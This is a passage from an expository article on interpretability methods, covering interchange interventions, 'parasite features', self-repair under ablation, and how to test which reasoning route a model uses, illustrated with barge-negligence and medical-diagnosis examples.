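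Sutter and colleagues trained each network to use one of two programs with this logical form, so they knew which program it used and could check the test itself. With linear maps, IIA was about 100% for the right program and 75% for the wrong one in networks trained on the first program, and about 100% and 65% in networks trained on the second. With non-linear maps, the difference nearly disappeared in the first case and disappeared completely in the second.

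Linear maps therefore distinguished the programs here. But the researchers had trained the network to hold the variables in fixed coordinates, where a simple map could easily find them. An ordinary language model might hold the same variables in a form that is harder to find. A linear map may then miss what the network encodes, but a flexible one may match anything, and no agreed principle determines how much flexibility to allow. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

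A related problem is non-identifiability, where the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several programs can match the same network, and that one program can match different parts of it. So even if Hand's formula passes an interchange test on the barge cases, the researcher still has to test the other groupings of its factors.

### Parasite features

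Alignment maps can still produce false matches when they are restricted to linear ones. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes a false match that needs only two directions. A discriminative direction separates inputs into two groups, and a steering direction changes the output when the activation is moved along it. A parasite feature results when the alignment map joins these two directions even though they operate independently in the network.

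The main example uses English grammar. A verb agrees with its subject in number, so "is" follows both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter". A false rule might say that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". No competent model follows this rule, so a test for a variable that carries gender to the verb should fail.

If we add a neuron that records the subject's gender to a model that handles number correctly, but give the neuron no outgoing connections, the model behaves exactly as before. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Swapping the combined variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model produce "are". In a real model, the gender direction may also affect behavior, since the model may use it to choose between "he" and "she".

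The algebra shows why linear maps make this easy. When a researcher swaps one coordinate of a linear map, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1.$$

Here $r$ is the direction along which the swap measures the difference between source and base, and $w$ is the direction in which it pushes the base. These directions are the same in a rotation but can differ in a general linear map, where the swap can measure the difference along a gender direction and push the base along a number direction.

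Suppose gender is $-1$ for the man and $1$ for the woman, and number is $-2$ for both because both are singular. The verb becomes plural when number rises above 0. With activations written as (gender, number), let $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2.5)$. Swapping from the woman to the man adds $2 \times (1, 2.5) = (2, 5)$, so number rises to 3 and the verb becomes "are". Swapping from another man, whose gender is $-0.8$, raises number by only 0.5, so the verb stays singular, as the false rule predicts. A rotation that combined the gender and number directions equally would raise number by only 1 in the swap from the woman, leaving the verb singular. It would make the verb plural only if the two gender values differed by more than 4.

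The paper's theorem generalises this example. A linear map can always produce a parasite feature if the two groups are far enough apart, vary little internally, and don't lie too close to the point where the output switches. Rotations can also produce one, under stricter conditions.

Unlike a dormant pathway, a parasite feature may have a steering direction that is active in ordinary use. The swap can result in an activation that the model often produces, but not for these inputs. A check for abnormal activations after the swap could therefore miss the parasite feature.

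### Grammar, addition and sentiment

The researchers tested the false gender rule on real models by training maps on 400 pairs of sentences and evaluating them on 50 others. The maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, with an extra linear transformation of two coordinates. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, these maps were enough for gender to control the verb. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

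The measure of success was how far the swap shifted the log odds towards the predicted verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the extra transformation and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation scored slightly higher, at 2.53 against 2.46. So even rotations, the maps that DAS normally uses, can produce a substantial false result in at least one model.

The second task was to find the carry in two-digit addition, which was barely possible with rotations in Llama 3.1 8B. With the extra transformation, swapping the carry worked reliably on sums outside the training set, so it looks as if the transformation revealed something that couldn't be found with the simpler maps.

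Three checks suggest otherwise. The first was to move activations to many points in the plane the map had found and record how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but the answer changed by ten when activations moved in the perpendicular direction. In genuine subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

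The researchers also removed the plane from the activation. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. If the model needed this plane to carry the one, removing it should have caused many more errors, unless other components made up for the loss.

The most telling check tested false hypotheses, in which the carry changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No method of addition works this way, but the maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every number. Success with 10 is therefore no evidence that the model uses a carry variable. The researchers acknowledge that the model could still use one, because it might represent the carry non-linearly.

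The same method made a sentence's topic control its sentiment. In sentences like "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding", the sentiment should depend on the adjectives. The researchers trained a map to treat entertainment as positive and food as negative. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, swaps between topics made the predicted label 37 times more probable relative to the other label, on average.

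A passed test is most dangerous when the hypothesis is plausible, because researchers then have less reason to doubt the result. Probably nobody would seriously propose that food makes a sentence negative, and Sutter and colleagues agree that such absurd features are harmless in themselves.

### A false variable for reasonable care

Reasonable care is that kind of hypothesis. Suppose a model reads stories about barge owners and says whether each is liable. One direction in its activations separates careful owners from careless ones, perhaps because the model uses this to predict how other characters will react. Another direction steers the answer towards "liable". But the model decides liability by whether the owner broke a harbor rule, and in the researcher's stories every careless owner has broken one and no careful owner has.

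The model's ordinary verdicts then look correct. If the map joins the two directions, swapping "careless" into a story about a careful owner changes the verdict to "liable", and swapping in "careful" has the opposite effect. The model therefore passes the interchange test for reasonable care, even though its ordinary verdicts depend only on the rule.

Stories in which carelessness and rule-breaking don't coincide would expose the problem. For example, an owner might leave the barge unattended in a storm when no rule requires an attendant. The model would find him not liable because he broke no rule. Yet if the researcher used this story as a source, the parasite feature would still carry the value "careless" into another story and make the model find the owner there liable. The feature therefore can't be the basis of the model's ordinary verdicts, because the same value didn't make the model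 find the first owner liable.

### What the safeguards rule out

Researchers can restrict the map to keep it from doing the reasoning itself. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, they think researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. A researcher testing for reasonable care could report the results for several kinds of map, so that readers can see how much flexibility the match required. Restricting the map isn't enough on its own, because the gender experiment shows that even a rotation can join unrelated directions.

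Held-out inputs guard against maps that have memorised their training examples only if they differ from those examples in the right way. New names exposed the match with an untrained Pythia model, but new sentences with familiar names didn't. For reasonable care, a map trained on stories about barges should also work on stories about cars and ladders that use different words for what the owner did. Passing that test still wouldn't rule out a parasite feature. The sentiment map passed on entirely new vocabulary, and a direction that separates careful from careless people could likewise apply to all of these stories.

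A researcher can test deliberately false hypotheses to measure how easily the method passes anything. These tests should use the same kind of map, amount of training and layer as the real one. In the barge case, the researcher could keep the two groups of owners but train the map to make carelessness control an unrelated answer, such as whether the barge carried flour or coal. They could also keep the verdict and train the map to make the cargo control it. If these maps score as well as the one for reasonable care, the reasonable-care map's score is worthless as evidence. If they fail, the real result gains some support, although a false hypothesis can also fail because no suitable steering direction exists for it. An untrained network is also a useful control, but mainly for flexible maps, because it may have no steering direction for a linear map to exploit.

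The remaining safeguard is evidence about the pathway from something other than the swap. One test is to remove the directions that the map found, but here that could mislead. The plane for reasonable care includes the direction that steers towards "liable", and verdicts based on harbor rules depend on that direction too. Removing the plane could therefore ruin those verdicts even though care plays no part in them. Removal was informative in the addition experiment because it hardly changed accuracy.

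A more specific test would move an activation only along the direction that separates careful from careless owners, leaving the steering direction unchanged. If the model bases its verdict on care, its later layers should turn this change into a different verdict. If the verdict stays the same across many stories but the full swap changes it, the swap's effect probably comes from the push towards "liable" that the map supplied.

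## How can a step be verified when several routes are valid?

In the last example, the model was checking whether an owner had broken a harbor rule, while the researcher thought it was judging his care. Checking the rule may still be sound reasoning. If the rule is part of a safety statute, most US courts treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself (negligence per se). A court can also weigh the risk against the cost of precautions, or compare the facts with decided cases. Judge Hand did both in *Carroll Towing*.

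In medicine, too, people can reach the same conclusion by different routes. One pharmacist may know from the label that patients mustn't take clarithromycin with simvastatin, while another works out that simvastatin will build up because clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that breaks it down. A physician can recognise a disease from a typical pattern of findings, reason from how the disease would affect the body, or rule out the alternatives one by one.

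A reasoning route is a valid sequence of steps from the facts to a conclusion, and some conclusions can be reached by several routes. In the two-hop question about *Imagine*, every valid route goes through John Lennon, so his absence from the hidden steps suggests that the model took a shortcut. But a model that finds a barge owner negligent without weighing any risks may be applying the statute instead. A test for one route can therefore miss valid reasoning by another.

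### One expert's reasons as the answer key

Tests of written reasoning have the same problem. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, collected 14,489 diagnostic cases from published case reports, together with the reasons the doctors gave. Language models extracted the reasons. Physicians who reviewed 100 cases agreed 93% of the time that the extracted steps were faithful to the report and clinically relevant. If $R_i$ is the set of reasons in report $i$ and $T_i$ is the set in the model's written reasoning, the model's reasoning recall is

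$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|R_i \cap T_i|}{|R_i|}.$$

DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, had the highest recall of the models tested on 897 test cases, at 64.2%. In 48.0% of the cases, at least one of its ten attempts found the right diagnosis.

In one case, a patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The doctors diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and other medical or drug-related causes. A psychiatrist who argued mainly from the nature and duration of the symptoms might mention only one of these three exclusions and score 33%. The score wouldn't show whether the psychiatrist's argument was incomplete or just different.

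The measure doesn't penalise extra reasons, because case reports may leave out sound ones. But if a model replaces one of the report's reasons with another sound reason, the original still counts as missing. The measure also tends to reward length. Across the models, recall correlated with the length of the written reasoning ($r = 0.79$) at least as strongly as with diagnostic performance ($r = 0.71$), so a model might raise its score by listing as many diseases as it can. Wu and colleagues caution against treating the doctors' reasons as a single gold standard.

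The legal test from Luo and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a vague term such as "dwelling" applies, also compares the model's explanation with only one set of reasons, the court's. GPT-4o rates the explanation from 1 to 10 for consistency with those reasons, and a wrong decision scores zero. A court that has found one sufficient ground needn't discuss others, so a model that gives a different but sound ground could get a low score.

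The expert's argument may not be the best one. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, used case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert works through a difficult diagnosis for colleagues. Five physicians compared the experts' written discussions with those of an AI system called CaBot, without knowing which was which. In 44 ratings covering 22 cases, they consistently preferred CaBot's on all four measures, including how well the discussion justified each possible diagnosis. Polished writing may partly explain the ratings. Still, scoring CaBot by its overlap with the expert would have counted its different arguments as omissions.

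An answer key could instead list several routes and give credit for the one the model completes best. If $R_k$ is the set of steps in route $k$, the score would be

$$\max_k \frac{|R_k \cap T|}{|R_k|}.$$

For negligence, the statutory route might have three steps: the statute applies, the owner broke it, and he had no excuse. A model that gave all three would score 100% even if it never mentioned the cost of an attendant. Experts would still have to agree on which routes to include.

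### When removing a step changes nothing

A single model can also reach the same answer by several routes. If it both applies the statute and weighs the risk, and either is enough for a verdict of negligence, the verdict is overdetermined, and disabling one route leaves it unchanged. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that overdetermining causes, in the usual sense, contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. Asking whether the house would have survived without one of the fires suggests that neither fire mattered.

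*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that researchers systematically miss redundant causes in neural networks. It also describes preemption, in which either of two components could produce the answer but one acts only when the other fails. According to the paper, removing components one at a time would reveal the active component but not its backup. But if the backup compensates completely, removing the active component leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that checks only the answer will miss the active component too.

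Real models do compensate, though usually not completely. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the original answer. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored most of the lost score. Part of this came from another attention layer that contributed more than before, which looks like a backup. The rest doesn't look like one, since it came from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

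Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads in several model families on general text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount repaired varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to the model's final rescaling. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the activation, and because the model divides by a factor proportional to that length, the remaining contributions count for more. If the answer survives for this reason, its survival isn't evidence of a second reasoning route.

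Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that much apparent self-repair is a counterweight that was active all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this core signal, they changed it in steps. At dose $\lambda = 1$ the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at $-1$ it has its value for the opposite answer. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ to the right verdict roughly follows

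$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. The component contributes $-2$ in the normal model, so it opposes the right answer, but its contribution rises to $-0.5$ at half the dose and $1$ at zero. A researcher who compared only the first and last values might think a backup had switched on.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the researchers checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated. But the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. A true-or-false question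 is also simpler than a legal judgement with two possible grounds.

The method could still help with negligence. A researcher could gradually weaken the signal for "broke the statute" and record how much the components that weigh risk contribute. If those components are a backup, they should stay inactive until the signal becomes weak and then switch on. If they are a counterweight, their contribution should change steadily as the signal weakens. If they are a second route that always runs in parallel, their contribution should stay about the same throughout.

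### Statute or weighing?

The causal models from the earlier sections can show which route a network uses, provided the researcher writes a program for each route and finds inputs on which the programs' predictions differ. Suppose a statute requires barges to have an attendant aboard at night. The attendant costs \$10, and the expected loss from leaving the barge unattended is \$2 in calm weather and \$200 in a storm. The owner left the barge unattended and has no excuse.

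One program outputs "negligent" if the owner broke the statute. Another does so if hiring an attendant would have cost less than the expected loss. A third computes both results and outputs "negligent" if either condition holds. The third is closest to the law, because obeying a statute doesn't usually prove that someone took reasonable care.

| Barge left unattended | Statute | Weighing | Either is enough |
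|---|---|---|---|
| By day, calm | Not negligent | Not negligent | Not negligent |
| At night, calm | Negligent | Not negligent | Negligent |
| By day, storm | Not negligent | Negligent | Negligent |
| At night, storm | Negligent | Negligent | Negligent |

The calm night and the stormy day distinguish the three programs, but a stormy night doesn't, because both grounds apply.

Interchange interventions can test whether the network holds the two results separately. The next table shows each program's verdict after the researcher imports a result from another case. If a program doesn't use the imported result, its verdict stays the same.

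| Base case | Imported result | Statute | Weighing | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, storm | "No breach", from a calm day | Not negligent | Negligent | Negligent |
| Night, storm | "Attendant not worth the cost", from a calm day | Negligent | Not negligent | Negligent |
| Night, storm | Both results, from a calm day | Not negligent | Not negligent | Not negligent |
| Day, storm | "Attendant not worth the cost", from a calm night | Not negligent | Not negligent | Not negligent |

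If either ground is enough for the verdict, swapping either result alone won't change it, but swapping both will. A researcher who tried only single swaps might wrongly conclude that the network used neither the statute nor the weighing.

The last row helps rule out a copied answer. Under the third program, the owner is negligent in both the stormy day case and the calm night case. Importing the weighing result removes the only ground for negligence in the stormy day case, so the answer should change to "not negligent". A network that copied the source's verdict would still answer "negligent". This swap could still succeed through a parasite feature, so it needs the same safeguards as any other interchange test.

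### Programs that vary with the input

A network might also use different routes for different cases. Suppose half the cases come from harbors with the statute and half from harbors without it. The network follows the statute where there is one and weighs the risk elsewhere. The weighing program would predict every swap correctly in the second group. In the first, it would be right about half the time by chance if the two results were independent and balanced. Its overall interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be

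$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 75\%.$$

Li and colleagues broke down middling scores like this one by looking for groups of inputs on which the swaps worked.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap matched one program. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) instead assign different groups of inputs to different programs. For a given input, only the variables of its assigned program are active. Inputs that none of these programs explains well enough go to a trivial program, which maps the input straight to the answer without specifying any steps in between.

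The trivial program matters because it is always right but explains nothing. The researchers therefore report a second measure alongside IIA, which they call strength:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial program}}{\text{number of all inputs}}.$$

To form the groups, they choose a minimum IIA. For each program, they then build the largest group they can that meets this minimum, adding inputs greedily and starting with those whose swaps succeed most often. They assign the largest of these groups to its program and repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

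They tested this on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers or evaluate logical expressions. One can evaluate "not (not X and Y)" from the inside out, or use De Morgan's law to rewrite it as "X or not Y". When they required 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at layer 10, each program with a single hidden variable covered at most about half of the 64 possible expressions. One combination of programs covered 75%, and another, which included a variable from the De Morgan route, covered 88%.

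This is good evidence that one program wasn't enough, but weaker evidence that the network switched between the two routes. In the half of the expressions with no "not" in front of the brackets, the De Morgan variable has the same value as the corresponding variable in the direct route. The 75% combination also joined an earlier and a later stage of the same calculation, so inputs can differ in how far the network has got by that layer as well as in which route it takes. When the researchers lowered the required IIA to 80%, every program covered all the inputs, so the test no longer distinguished between the programs.

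The procedure also forms the groups from the same swaps it then uses them to explain. In the barge case, a researcher could avoid this by defining the groups in advance, such as by whether the harbor has a statute, and testing them on new stories. If the prediction held, it would also show that the network makes a legal mistake, because in a harbor with the statute it would excuse an owner who left his barge unattended in a daytime storm on the ground that he had broken no rule.

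A combined model assigns each input to one route, so it doesn't describe a network that applies the statute and weighs the risk in the same case. Describing such a network requires a single program that contains both variables, like the third program in the tables above.

### A different route or a shortcut?

These methods can show which facts a model uses, but not whether the facts justify its answer. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of cases. Comparing a model's reasons with one expert's can't distinguish incorrect reasoning from a valid alternative, since both differ from the expert's.

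Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, examined this by giving models different combinations of findings from the same case. They tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 900 cases from three datasets, including *MedCaseReasoning*. For each combination $T$, they measured the margin $v(T)$, which is the log-probability of a diagnosis minus that of its strongest competitor. They then calculated how much a pair of findings $a$ and $b$ changed the margin beyond their separate effects:

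$$I(a,b) = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

Suppose the margin is 0 without either finding and 4 with one or both. Removing one finding from the full case doesn't change the margin, but $I = 4 - 4 - 4 + 0 = -4$, which shows that either finding can substitute for the other. A negative value may also mean that one finding supports a competing diagnosis, so the researchers considered what each finding normally suggests. They calculated similar values for groups of three findings.

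On DDXPlus, the dataset with the most structured findings, conflict between diagnoses made up 42.7% of the total strength of these interactions, support from appropriate findings 36.6%, and redundancy among supporting findings 4.4%. Many interactions that look odd as numbers were therefore consistent with ordinary diagnostic reasoning.

Five medically trained reviewers then judged 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model had produced them or how the audit had classified them.

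| Audit's classification | Valid | Questionable | Invalid or shortcut-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate support | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict between diagnoses | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Background or history | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Suspected misuse of an absent finding | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Control or unclear | 19 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewers judged 11 of the 130 interactions invalid, all from a group of 20 suspected of misusing an absent finding. In some of the 11, the statement that the patient had not travelled recently increased support for asthma or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The reviewers accepted the other 9 interactions in the group, so a suspicious pattern can have a sound explanation. The sample deliberately included many strong and suspicious interactions, so the proportion judged invalid can't be used to estimate how often models misuse evidence.

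Testing the findings one at a time would have detected none of the 11 cases, and testing them in pairs would have detected only four. This comparison favors the larger search because that search supplied the cases, but it fits the broader point that redundant causes are easy to miss.

Removing evidence can also give ambiguous results. Buckley and colleagues left out normal findings that a doctor would have to look for specifically, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes. The models' accuracy for the top diagnosis fell by only about 2–3% on average. The remaining findings may have been enough for a sound diagnosis, or the models may have underused the normal ones.

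A finding that supports a model's answer in one case can be a distraction in another. Liao and colleagues found that in one example, removing skin findings lowered the margin for lupus, a disease that often affects the skin, by 7.50. Skin findings also interacted with other evidence for an inguinal hernia, even though they have no direct relevance to it. Removing them raised the margin and didn't change the hernia's rank, so the model's answer didn't depend on them.

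A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, was harder to judge. Removing it from one patient's notes lowered the margin for that disease by 9.50 in Qwen2.5 7B, which still ranked the disease first. In BioMistral 7B, removing it lowered the margin by 6.13 and changed the leading diagnosis. Family history is relevant, but Liao and colleagues call the effect shortcut-like because the exact name of the disease in the notes seems to have had too much influence. A useful follow-up would describe the relative's illness without naming it. This description should still raise the margin if the model relied on the family history, but much less if it relied on the name.

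The audit measures only how a model's answers change when the evidence changes, so it can't show whether a model that used the right findings combined them through a sound intermediate step.

The barge case allows similar tests of reasoning by analogy. A model might compare a new case with that of the bargee who went ashore for breakfast. It might find the new owner negligent because his bargee also had reason to expect the lines to come loose, which is a sound comparison, or merely because that bargee had also gone for breakfast. If the researcher changes breakfast to a haircut, the verdict should stay the same. If the researcher instead specifies that nobody could have expected the lines to come loose, the analogy no longer supports blame, and the verdict should change unless another ground remains, such as a statute that required the bargee to be aboard.
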